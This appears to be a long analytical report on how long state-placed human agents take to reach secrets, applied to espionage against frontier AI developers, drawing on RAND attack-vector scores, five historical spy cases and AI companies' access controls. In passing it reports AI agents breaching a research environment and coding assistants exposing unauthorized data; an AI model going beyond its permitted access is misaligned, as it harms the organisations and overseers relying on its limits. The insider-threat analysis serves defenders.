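# How long placed agents take to reach secrets, and whether that suits spying on frontier AI developers

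## What placed agents are and what they could take from an AI developer

A placed agent is a person who already works for a state when they apply for the job that will give them access to secrets. Intelligence services have used such people against foreign ministries, armies and one another. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, now hold secrets that a state might want just as much. But a placement may take years, because the agent has to qualify, get hired and earn enough trust to see anything worth stealing. Rivals overtake a leading AI model within weeks or months, so a state that begins a placement today is aiming at secrets that don't exist yet.

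Whether that can work depends on two lengths of time. Time to access runs from when the state decides to use a person to when that person first sees the secret material the state wants. Useful life is how long a stolen item gives its holder something the holder could not have obtained freely or found independently.

In 2024 RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which deals with the theft of finished models. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the same framework to the know-how behind the models. Both reports are for defenders. They list the ways an attacker could get at the material, which they call attack vectors, and grade attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Both lists include "candidate placement", RAND's name for getting one's own agent hired.

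### The routes into a company

A person is a placed agent because of a prior tie to a state, regardless of their passport or place of birth. An engineer who agreed last year to report to a foreign intelligence service and now applies to an AI company is a placed agent from the day they apply, even if the state had nothing to do with their education or earlier jobs.

In a directed career, a state steers a real person's studies and jobs towards sensitive work over years. For example, an intelligence service might encourage a student to earn a genuine doctorate in machine learning and then seek work at a frontier AI company.

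Recruitment in place means that the state wins the cooperation of someone who already works at the target. Robert Hanssen, whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite as a case of cooperation for money, was already an FBI agent when he began selling secrets to Moscow. The state doesn't have to get an agent hired and wait years, but it does have to find an employee who is willing or whom it can pressure.

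A remote hire is someone who works from a distance and may never meet their employer in person. For example, a programmer might interview by video and then write code from another country. Most remote hires are who they claim to be, and the only ones relevant here are those secretly acting for a state.

Contractors work for the company but are not its employees. They may be individual consultants or staff of an outside firm that runs part of the company's systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate what access through an outside firm can lead to with the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which the attackers used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

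RAND's categories do not exactly match these five. Its candidate placement category covers both the placed agent and the directed career. Recruitment in place falls under headings such as bribes, cooperation and extortion, and contractors fall under vendors with access to information. Neither list has a separate entry for remote hires, which is a gap for anyone comparing the routes.

### Weights and research insights

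Two kinds of secret are worth placing an agent to steal. The more obvious one is the model itself. Training an AI model produces a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights. According to RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the structure that the developers fixed before training began, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

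The file is tempting to steal because training a model costs far more than running a copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. These are 2024 figures for models that are now old, but a thief still avoids the whole cost of training.

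Model weights are awkward to steal. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. The company can also keep the weights on a small number of servers. Many people use the model, but RAND notes that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. An agent could therefore hold a good job at a frontier company for a long time without ever having permission to copy them. Stealing the weights of an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can download them.

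The other target is research insight, meaning a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. RAND calls this "algorithmic insight". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more efficiently, but exclude the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

A single insight, such as a training recipe, may exist as code, as an internal document, as a thread in the company's chat system and in the heads of the people who wrote it. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while other insights fit into a few sentences. Participants in the 2026 study told the researchers that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at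 a party. When sorting workshop comments, the researchers described insights as ideas that someone could share in a 30-minute call, including knowledge of what does *not* work. A competitor can save a good deal of money by learning which experiments failed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The size of the weights gives them some protection, which a short idea lacks. A company can confine some techniques to a small team, but engineers and other staff need many others to do their jobs, and each additional person who knows a technique is another possible source of a leak.

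A stolen insight also differs from a stolen model in that the thief can't run it. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A state that had obtained the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, but it would have needed the chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those may get little from an insight except the chance to pass it to someone better equipped. The researchers say an insight can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

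A state doesn't need a spy to learn techniques that outsiders can infer from a product's behaviour. The researchers give the general concept of reasoning models as one that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer. But a subtle training trick may leave no trace visible to outsiders. An insider is most valuable to a state for obtaining hidden techniques like this, and for obtaining the model's weights.

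To take the weights, an agent needs the right permissions, or a way round them, on one occasion, and a means of moving an enormous file. An ordinary research job and a good memory may be enough for collecting insights, and the agent can keep doing so for as long as the job lasts, so a placement could be productive even if it never brought the agent near the weights.

### RAND's account of candidate placement

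Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat candidate placement as a sophisticated form of insider recruitment. The adversary employs and trains people before they join the organisation and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive roles. The researchers repeat the 2024 report's judgement that the method is costly but highly effective once deployed.

They add that a state using the method at scale can draw on agents it trained long before it chose a particular organisation as a target. Much of the time needed to gain access would therefore already have passed when the state first took an interest in AI companies. This depends on the state having someone suitable, since an agent prepared for a career in diplomacy is of little use in a machine-learning team.

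Preparing agents in advance also has limited benefits. RAND observes that states with large standing capabilities spend much less on each additional attack than the full cost of developing the means, since they can use those means many times. That is plainly true of software for breaking into computers, but less true of people, because a trained agent can normally hold only one full-time job at a time, and exposure in that job is likely to end the agent's usefulness everywhere else.

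### How feasible RAND's experts think it is

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A level describes the effort behind one operation, so the same state can act at OC4 against one company and at OC5 against another. RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 at every level. The scores divide the chance of success into 20-point bands, from up to 20 percent for a score of 1 to more than 80 percent for a score of 5. The table compares candidate placement with the two vectors closest to recruitment in place and to contractors.

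| Level | An operation comparable to | Candidate placement | Bribes and cooperation | Vendors with access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders acting on their own | 1 | 4 | 2 |
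| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 |

On these scores, candidate placement is a method for states. Criminal groups and industrial spies at OC3 have a good chance of bribing or persuading an employee but almost no chance of planting one. Even at OC4, bribery scores higher than placement, which matches it only at OC5.

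OC5, the highest level, has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4, the next level down. RAND describes OC4 as the standard work of leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, and estimates that the most capable states can mount more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that those states give the highest priority. RAND assumes that operations at both levels have state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

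Time matters most here. An OC4 operation lasts a year, and only the OC5 definition allows "years" for one operation. A year is too short to put a student through a doctorate, and it leaves little time to get even a qualified person hired and trusted. The middling score at OC4 makes most sense if the state already has a suitable agent to send, although RAND does not state this and it is an inference from the definitions.

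The scores describe a single attempt, and a state can make several. Three independent attempts, each with a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, would have a roughly 78 to 94 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts on one company would not be independent, because every applicant goes through the same hiring process, so repetition would help less.

In the 2024 study, "success" means that a step directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. A score of 5 for placement is therefore not an 80 percent chance of stealing the model. The experts were also scoring attacks on an imagined average technology company with only commonly available security, and a frontier developer may be harder to enter. However, RAND warns that its assessments may understate the threat, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of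 the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The scores are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. It collected their estimates, showed them draft scores and then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their views on human intelligence varied widely, and their views on every kind of attack diverged more at OC4 and OC5 than at lower levels. The 3 and the 5 for candidate placement are therefore among the less certain scores in the study.

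The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a smaller group of 20 participants, three of whom had expertise in human-intelligence attacks. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged whether each vector was feasible, yes or no, and the team combined their answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack possible, not that it is likely to succeed.

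Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern, and the summary of the 2026 report describes such threats as highly feasible at all five levels. That does not mean an amateur could plant an agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vectors open to even the weakest attackers, such as exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and former employees. Their chapter on attack vectors does not assess candidate placement separately for each level, so the 2024 scores are the ones to use.

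Those scores don't account for time beyond the limit built into each level. An OC5 operation that spends four years getting an agent into a company counts as a success if the agent then helps with the theft, whether the stolen model is that month's best or one that competitors surpassed long before.

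## How long placed agents and directed careers take to reach secrets

RAND allows "several years" for an operation of the highest priority, which could mean three years or fifteen. Narrowing that range requires dates from real placements, and few are public. Court papers, an official review and historical accounts give usable dates for five people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US defence intelligence. Günter Guillaume, an East German agent, became an aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver to apply for US government jobs. Ji Chaoqun, an engineering student in Chicago, worked for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The United States accuses Sergey Cherkasov of working for Russian intelligence under a false Brazilian identity.

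Montes reached secrets in nine months and Guillaume in about fourteen years. The other three never reached any.

### The four stages

Preparation starts when the state decides to use a person and ends when that person can apply for the job with a fair chance of getting it. Its length depends on what the person still lacks. Someone who already has the right degree, languages and citizenship needs very little, but a doctorate takes years however much the state spends. A false identity adds more years. In a sworn statement from March 2023, filed in the US Department of Justice's case *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, an FBI agent says that Russian "illegals", who live abroad under false names, train extensively before they leave, and that some then study for degrees and take ordinary jobs in the target country.

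Entry is the time it takes to get into the country or profession and start work there. Its length depends largely on the employer. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses intelligence for the US military, hired Montes three months after she applied. The CIA took much longer with Shriver. According to the US Department of Justice's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy*, Chinese officers gave him $40,000 in 2007 for applying to the agency, and in December 2009 the CIA told him to report in May 2010 for final processing.

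Advancement is the stage between an agent's first job and the post that gives access to secrets. Its length depends on how the organisation promotes people, how widely it shares information, and luck. Guillaume spent this stage as a party functionary in Frankfurt, as Birkbeck's *Günter Guillaume* recounts, and moved to the Chancellery in Bonn after the Social Democrats took over the government in 1969. When East Germany sent him west in 1956, it could not have known how long the Social Democrats would stay in opposition.

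The last stage runs from arrival in the post to the first useful report. Strictly, time to access ends early in this stage, when the agent first sees the material. Montes handled Secret and Top Secret documents from her arrival at the DIA, but the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes much of her first year as training and waiting for full access. She later told investigators that when she started she couldn't tell a corporal from a colonel. An agent who doesn't yet understand the work will struggle to pick out what matters.

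An agent can send less valuable reports long before reaching any secrets. Judge St. Eve (2024), in *United States v. Ji Chaoqun*, recounts that Ji bought background reports on eight scientists for an MSS officer in August 2015, two years and seven months after his first contact with the ministry. He had no security clearance and needed none, because the reports were on sale. Cherkasov allegedly sent his handler the names of people he had met through his US university in January 2020, and in 2021 he drafted reports on American thinking about Ukraine. The FBI agent believes some of the material in those reports came from an online discussion with a former professor. Such early reports may make it easier for a state to wait years for secrets.

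### Five cases with dates

The times in the table run from the earliest public sign that the state was using the person. The decisions to use them came earlier, by an unknown amount, so the times are underestimates. "Sensitive access" means access to the secrets the state wanted, or the closest equivalent with a known date.

| Agent and state | Earliest sign of tasking | Entry | First sensitive access | Time to access | Outcome |
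|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes, Cuba | December 1984: agrees to help | September 1985: DIA | September 1985 | 9 months | FBI arrest in September 2001; 25-year sentence |
| Günter Guillaume, East Germany | 1956: goes west on assignment | 1957: Social Democratic Party | About 1970: Federal Chancellery | About 14 years | Arrest in April 1974; conviction in 1975 |
| Glenn Duffie Shriver, China | October 2004: contact with Chinese officers | Never | Never | None after 5 years 7 months | Withdrawal from CIA screening in 2010; 4-year sentence |
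| Ji Chaoqun, China | January 2013: meets an MSS recruiter | August 2013: United States; May 2016: US Army Reserves | Never | None after 5 years 8 months | Conviction in 2022; 8-year sentence |
| Sergey Cherkasov, Russia (alleged) | October 2009: false birth certificate | August 2018: US master's degree | Never | None after 12 years 5 months | Dutch refusal of entry in April 2022; Brazilian fraud conviction |

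After her arrest, Montes insisted that Cuba had no part in her choice of the DIA. During plea negotiations, however, her own lawyer offered a statement that the Cubans had specifically targeted her to apply there and had helped with the application. In either case, she had been working for Cuba for about six months when she applied, so the dispute doesn't affect the timing or her status as a placed agent.

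The date Guillaume arrived at the Chancellery is uncertain. Willy Brandt Biography's *Guillaume, Günter* gives 1969, Deutschlandmuseum's *A spy at the heart of the West German government!* gives 1970, and a secret note that the CIA (1974) wrote the day after his arrest gives 1970 or 1971. His time to access was therefore between thirteen and fifteen years. Deutschlandmuseum also mentions several years of training by the Stasi, the East German security service, before he left, which would lengthen the total.

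The count for Ji ends in September 2018, when the period covered by his indictment ends. He was in the Army Reserves by then, but he was still talking about the jobs he would seek once he had citizenship and a clearance.

### The range and the median

Only Montes and Guillaume reached secrets, Montes after nine months and Guillaume after fourteen years, and the midpoint of those times would describe neither case. Leaving out Shriver, Ji and Cherkasov would make placement look far more reliable than it was. They belong in the calculation with the time each had already spent when the attempt collapsed. Statisticians call these values censored, meaning that they are minimums, because any eventual time to access would have been longer.

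In months, the five values in order are 9, at least 67, at least 68 (Ji), at least 149, and about 168. The three "at least" values can only go up, so the median is at least 68 months, or five years and eight months. It has no upper limit, because Shriver, Ji and Cherkasov might never have reached secrets however long they tried, in which case the typical placement in this group would never have reached them either.

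The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard way to estimate a median from censored data, gives a median of about fourteen years. After Montes gets access, an estimated 80 percent of agents still lack it, and that estimate doesn't change until Guillaume, the only person left in the sample, gets his. His career alone therefore determines the median. The method also assumes that agents whose attempts ended early had the same prospects as those who carried on, which is hard to believe of Shriver. The floor of five years and eight months is more modest but safer.

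The floor depends little on which cases are included. Excluding Cherkasov, who has not been tried on his US charges, lowers it by half a month. Moving Guillaume's date a year earlier or later does not change it.

The definition of access matters more, because an agent can start seeing secrets years before seeing the most valuable ones. Montes's first posts at the DIA dealt with El Salvador and Guatemala, and she began covering Nicaragua in 1990. The Department of Defense Inspector General describes US plans and intentions towards Cuba as a top priority for Cuban intelligence, and Montes got the Cuba desk only in February 1993, eight years and two months after she had agreed to help. Counting her access from that date would raise the floor for the median to the same figure. Guillaume's career has a similar gap. He was in the Chancellery by about 1970 but joined Brandt's personal staff in 1972,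 sixteen years after he went west, and held that post for only about eighteen months before his arrest.

### Why Montes was quick and Cherkasov slow

When Montes had dinner with a Cuban intelligence official in New York in December 1984, she already had nearly every qualification the DIA would ask for. She was a US citizen who spoke Spanish, had finished the coursework for a Johns Hopkins University master's degree that included Latin American studies, and had worked at the Department of Justice for five years. The government had also judged her eligible for its most restricted material because an FBI investigation in March 1980 had found nothing against her.

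Cuba got all this without waiting through the early years of Montes's career. She took her first government job in December 1979, years before any Cuban approached her. An agent directed from the start of that job and following the same path would have taken five years and nine months to reach the DIA, almost exactly the lower bound for the median.

She was also lucky that fighting in Central America had increased the DIA's need for analysts on the region. In early 1986 her managers asked for faster approval for the most sensitive material, saying they had too few people. The security staff agreed before finishing a new background investigation, relying partly on the one from 1980. Of the other agencies she applied to, the Naval Investigative Service turned her down, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency never replied, and a research division of the Library of Congress made its offer after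 she had committed to the DIA.

According to the US account, Cherkasov first had to acquire an identity. His Brazilian birth certificate dates from October 2009, and he obtained Brazilian identity documents in September 2010. Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) traced him to two degree programmes, at Trinity College Dublin and at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He began the Johns Hopkins course in August 2018 and started applying for jobs in January 2020, ten years and three months after the date of the birth certificate. At that point he had not yet been inside any organisation that held the secrets Russia wanted.

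Finding a job took him another two years and two months, compared with three months for Montes. He applied to the United Nations, the International Criminal Court (ICC), US companies, universities, think tanks, banks, a media outlet and the US government. Even this part of the process, which a good degree should have made easy, was slow for him, though he was applying during the pandemic and some of the posts required a clearance.

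No public evidence shows how much of this delay was necessary. His superiors may have been content to let him wait until something useful came up. His general education in international relations had kept many possible targets open to him. In early 2022, more than twelve years after the date on the birth certificate, governments and others referred alleged Russian crimes in Ukraine to the ICC, which made the court much more interesting to Moscow.

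A real identity does not guarantee speed. Guillaume had one and needed no advanced degree to become a party official, but he still took longer than anyone else in the table. His delay came in advancement, because the secrets he wanted were at the top of a political career. A state that starts with a ready person saves most of the preparation time and perhaps some of the entry time, but it saves no advancement time if the secrets are reserved for people with fifteen years' service.

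### The placements that failed

Three of the five placements ended before the agent saw anything secret, each for a different reason.

Shriver did not get past the CIA's screening. CBS News reports that he had tried twice to join the Foreign Service before he turned to the CIA. According to *China Checkers*, investigators became suspicious of his time in China, and he grew so nervous during a polygraph in 2010 that he withdrew on the spot. The authorities arrested him some months later as he was boarding a plane out of the country. He received a 48-month sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Michigan Man Sentenced 48 Months for Attempting to Spy*.

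Ji's downfall began in 2018, when the authorities in Belgium detained Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who had given him his tasks. An undercover FBI agent then approached Ji, pretending to be from the ministry and checking how exposed he was. Ji told the agent that he had joined the army under a programme that would speed up his citizenship, and that he then meant to get a clearance and a cybersecurity job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States* describes his aim as access to all of an agency's databases. He still had several steps to complete, and the plan was largely his own, since St. Eve notes that the MSS had not told him to enlist. His case is therefore a poor test of what the ministry could do with a careful plan.

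In a draft message that the FBI recovered, Cherkasov wrote that he had passed the ICC's security checks and that the court had accepted him as a junior analyst for an unpaid six-month trial. Dutch authorities refused him entry when he arrived to start. *US charges Russian spy who tried to infiltrate war crime court* reports that they thought he could have seen "highly valuable" intelligence on war crimes in Ukraine. If the court's checks had been the only barrier, the placement would have succeeded about twelve and a half years after the date on the birth certificate. Brazil convicted him of fraud over the false identity. His sentence was fifteen years according to ABC Color's *Brasil expulsa a ruso por presunto espionaje* (2026), but five according to Radio Svoboda's *Бразилія депортує росіянина, який працював на розвідку РФ у Штатах і Нідерландах*. In July 2026 Brazil published an order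 for his deportation without naming a destination.

The obstacle came late in all three cases. Shriver had been in contact with Chinese officers for more than five years when he took the polygraph, and in another case a single refusal at the Dutch border undid more than a decade of preparation. Directed careers generally have this drawback, because the state pays for the studies and the waiting before it finds out whether anyone will let the agent in.

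The financial losses were small. China paid Shriver a little over $70,000. Cherkasov's university costs were at least $119,500, and the FBI agent believes that Russian intelligence supplied the money. An intelligence service can afford many failures at that price if it can find enough suitable people and isn't in a hurry.

Five attempts, three of which failed, are too few to give a useful failure rate. Even if the five were a random sample of all placements, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The Associated Press, in *China's spying seeks secret US info*, counted at least 57 defendants in China-related prosecutions between 2008 and about the time of Shriver's sentencing in 2011. That total covers both espionage conspiracies and efforts to pass trade secrets to private businesses, so it is too broad to help estimate how often placements fail.

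### The bias of known cases

All five agents were caught, so they are not a random sample. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Inspector General, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and attributed Montes's capture to luck. If the official was right, better agents are missing from the table, and some of them may have reached secrets without trouble.

The table also omits agents who failed without being detected. An employer that rejects a placed agent for a weak interview never learns that the applicant was an agent. Shriver's two attempts to join the Foreign Service came to light only because the CIA's investigation later exposed him. If he had given up after the second, he might never have been discovered. So the table's failure rate could be too high or too low, and there is no good way to tell which.

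Time creates a further distortion, because an agent who takes longer to reach secrets has more chances to be found out first. If, for illustration, every agent runs a 5 percent risk of exposure each year, one who needs twelve years to reach secrets has a 46 percent chance of being exposed before getting there, while one who needs nine months has a 4 percent chance. Slow placements will therefore appear in court papers as failures much more often than quick ones, even if states attempt both equally often. Russian illegals fit this pattern. Radio Svoboda recalls the ten agents whom the FBI arrested in 2010 and a couple whom Slovenia arrested in 2022, some of whom had kept their real identities from their own children.

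Long careers after access have a similar effect. At the same 5 percent annual risk, sixteen years of spying like Montes's would carry a 56 percent chance of exposure, against 14 percent for an agent who left after three years. An agent who joins an organisation, takes its valuable secrets and resigns would probably never appear in a table like this one. Therefore, although the median for these five people is at least five years and eight months, the median for all placements could well be shorter.

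These cases are also a poor guide to spying on private companies, because four of the five agents sought jobs in national governments and the fifth was headed for an international court. Unlike the Soviet agent George Koval, who worked in a laboratory in the wartime atomic bomb project, none of them worked in research laboratories. Government employment rules caused much of the delay and failure. Ji needed citizenship before he could seek the clearance he wanted, and Shriver had to face a polygraph. Private companies do not generally impose these requirements, so a technology firm may be able to hire an engineer who could never work at the CIA.

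Removing those requirements would make entry faster, but it would not give an agent a missing doctorate or move a new employee to the team that holds the secrets. Even Montes, who had an approved clearance and delighted supervisors, needed more than seven years at the DIA to get the desk that mattered most to Cuba.

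## How soon a new employee of an AI company can reach sensitive material

Frontier AI companies have few long-serving staff to prefer over a newcomer, unlike the agency where Montes waited for the Cuba desk. Anthropic, for example, had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. At least 3,000 of them, or 57 percent, had therefore been there for nine months or less, and more if any of the earlier staff had left.

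OpenAI is growing almost as fast. Mint's *AI boom?* cites a Financial Times report that in March 2026 the company planned to grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. If it does, at least 44 percent of its staff will have arrived since March. Many of them will work in sales or product development and never see a training run. Still, a company where about half the people are new can't reserve its sensitive work for employees with ten years' service. Growth therefore shortens advancement, the stage that took Guillaume more than a decade.

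### Getting hired

Rapid growth has not made it easier for beginners to get hired. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring, while AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do more of the work. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, juniors have fallen from 27 percent of technical hires to 9 percent since early 2025. Unless total technical hiring at least tripled, the number of juniors hired also fell. In April 2026, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

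Hiring managers at Anthropic also put more weight than before on autonomy and judgment, which people mostly acquire by working, relative to specialist technical knowledge. A state that puts a student through a doctorate may therefore have to wait through some years of ordinary employment too. It also has to guess what employers will want, since someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 will apply in the early 2030s, and Anthropic's preferences shifted this much in less than two years. A state with an experienced researcher ready to apply avoids both problems.

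The evidence on background checks that can be dated comes from 2024, so it is too old to show what an applicant faces in late 2026. Saxena, in *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*, relayed a Financial Times report that both companies had increased their vetting of staff and applicants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his essay Situational Awareness that AI labs did "basically no background-checking". Both accounts could be right if the companies had done very little vetting before. Smaller developers may have done none. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, the former Justice Department official John Carlin says that some he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

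Even a thorough check cannot detect spying that starts later. The FBI investigated Montes in 1980, years before she began working for Cuba. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint in October 2026, that companies traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does afterwards. Screening by nationality is no substitute for better vetting. Montes and Shriver were both US citizens, and an employer cannot tell from a foreign passport whether its holder works for an intelligence service.

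### The first weeks

Programmers need to see code almost as soon as they start. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because the company stored most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and density may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. It was still in use in July 2026, when researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI say they broke into it.

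OpenAI says that this repository does not contain all its code, or the critical details of its models or their weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. It is therefore uncertain how much a programmer hired today would find in the main repository.

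Company chat may be just as revealing. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If so, any employee could have read the same details in their first week. The position at Anthropic is less clear. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive model details, but Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic user account records.

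Internal AI tools help newcomers find more material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show people information they aren't authorized to see. A US court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

On this evidence, an agent hired as a programmer or researcher could plausibly come across a research insight within weeks, though perhaps not one of the most valuable. Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from unnamed employees describing practices that the company says it has since tightened.

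### Restricted projects and model weights

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to restrict access to its most sensitive work. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company used a system called "information tenting", in which only people formally "read in" to a project could see or discuss it. Even senior staff could not see one another's projects. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which draws on the same report, adds that OpenAI's computers blocked outside connections unless someone approved them.

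Tenting could coexist with a widely readable code repository if OpenAI restricted a few projects and left everyday code open. A new employee would then see ordinary internal material quickly but would get access to a restricted project only when a manager wanted them on it, which might never happen.

How soon a new employee can reach a secret depends heavily on how many people the company allows to know it. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the AI labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at any one lab needed the implementation details of a particular breakthrough. He was arguing for tighter security and gave no source for either number, but if they are roughly right, a company could restrict access to far fewer people. If a company of 5,300 limited a technique to a team of 50, fewer than 1 percent of its staff would know it, and an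 agent's access would depend far more on their job than on their length of service. A specialist hired for that team might learn the technique in the first month, while someone in another department could stay for ten years without hearing of it.

Because most uses of a model do not require read access to its weights, an agent might test an unreleased model long before getting permission to copy it. Staff who run the training and serving systems are the most likely to need that permission, so a brilliant researcher could be a poor choice for stealing weights.

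### Turnover and transfers

Employees of AI companies often move to competitors, according to the Journal's report. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among the people Anthropic had recruited by July. A year earlier, Wilkins reported that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to nine figures. These are mostly prominent people, so their moves do not show how often ordinary researchers leave.

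Turnover can help a placed agent. A departure may open a place on a restricted team, and an offer from a competitor may give the agent access to a second company's secrets. But changing companies means another hiring process and another wait for sensitive work. It can also draw attention to what the person takes. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

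The company can also move the agent. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to improving the company's security infrastructure, one of Reuters's sources said. An agent among them could have lost access to the work the state wanted to follow. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance each year of being dismissed or moved off the relevant work. About 80 percent of agents would then remain after one year and 64 percent after two. If a company made newcomers wait two years for a restricted project, about a third of placed agents would be dismissed or moved before they could join it, even if the company never identified any of them.

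### Measures that make an agent wait

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for research insights. Each level is meant to stop attackers rated at the same number on RAND's scale of operational capacity, and includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists measures that would affect a new employee, and its last column is an inference from them.

| Level | Should stop | Measures that affect a new employee | Likely effect on a placed agent |
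|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Passwords, multifactor authentication and basic access management | Almost none |
| 2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Access according to role; sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it | Less to see outside the agent's own team |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders acting on their own | Screening of new hires; formal compartments; monitoring of behaviour; spot checks | Slower entry and a higher risk of exposure |
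| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Two-person or team access to the most sensitive insights; compartments separated by encryption; reporting of relationships; duty rotation | Access to one area of research at most |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no one working across the top compartments; no remote work on insights | A long delay before access, or rejection |

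These levels are benchmarks, and the study does not show that any company has reached a particular one. Its researchers think many frontier developers may already have the measures in levels 1 and 2.

Compartmentalization does not always lengthen the wait, because an agent hired into the right team would reach that team's secrets as quickly as before, though they would see little else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that at level 4 even a planted employee should reach only one area of insight, although detecting such a person would remain difficult. They call clearance at level 5 a more direct but still imperfect defence.

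Requiring approval by two people protects files better than ideas. It can stop one employee from copying weights alone, but a researcher can still remember a training method that they and a colleague were allowed to discuss.

The companies themselves have described only some of these measures. OpenAI has said that it uses separate repositories with strict access controls, keeps weights out of its main repository and regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. A spokesperson told the Journal that its security team includes people with experience of insider risk. After its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also described using AI models to search its systems for weaknesses such as excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Those searches could lead OpenAI to remove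 access that a new employee has only by mistake.

Outside evaluators have not confirmed how well these measures work. The claims about tenting, fingerprint checks and the blocking of outside connections depend on the Financial Times report, to which OpenAI responded only that it was investing heavily in security and privacy. None of the OpenAI statements mentions two-person approval or government-style clearance.

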